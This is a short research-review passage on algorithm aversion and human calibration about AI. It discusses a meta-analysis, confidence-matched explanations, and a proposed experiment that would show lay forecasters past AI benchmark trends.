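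*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 32 experiments that tried to reduce algorithm aversion. Such interventions can make people use algorithms more while making their expectations less accurate. Steyvers and colleagues came closer to improving accuracy. They matched the wording of explanations to the model's confidence, so that an uncertain answer began with "I am not sure". People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This helps people judge an answer they already have, but does not tell them what AI can do on other tasks.

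None of these experiments showed lay people recent benchmark results and then measured whether their forecasts of AI progress became more accurate. Lay members of the LEAP panel knew the best FrontierMath score at the time and still expected slow progress, which suggests that a current score may not be enough to make forecasts more accurate. Dated past scores would have shown them how quickly AI was improving, so an experiment could compare the forecasts of people who see only the latest score with those of people who see the whole trend.
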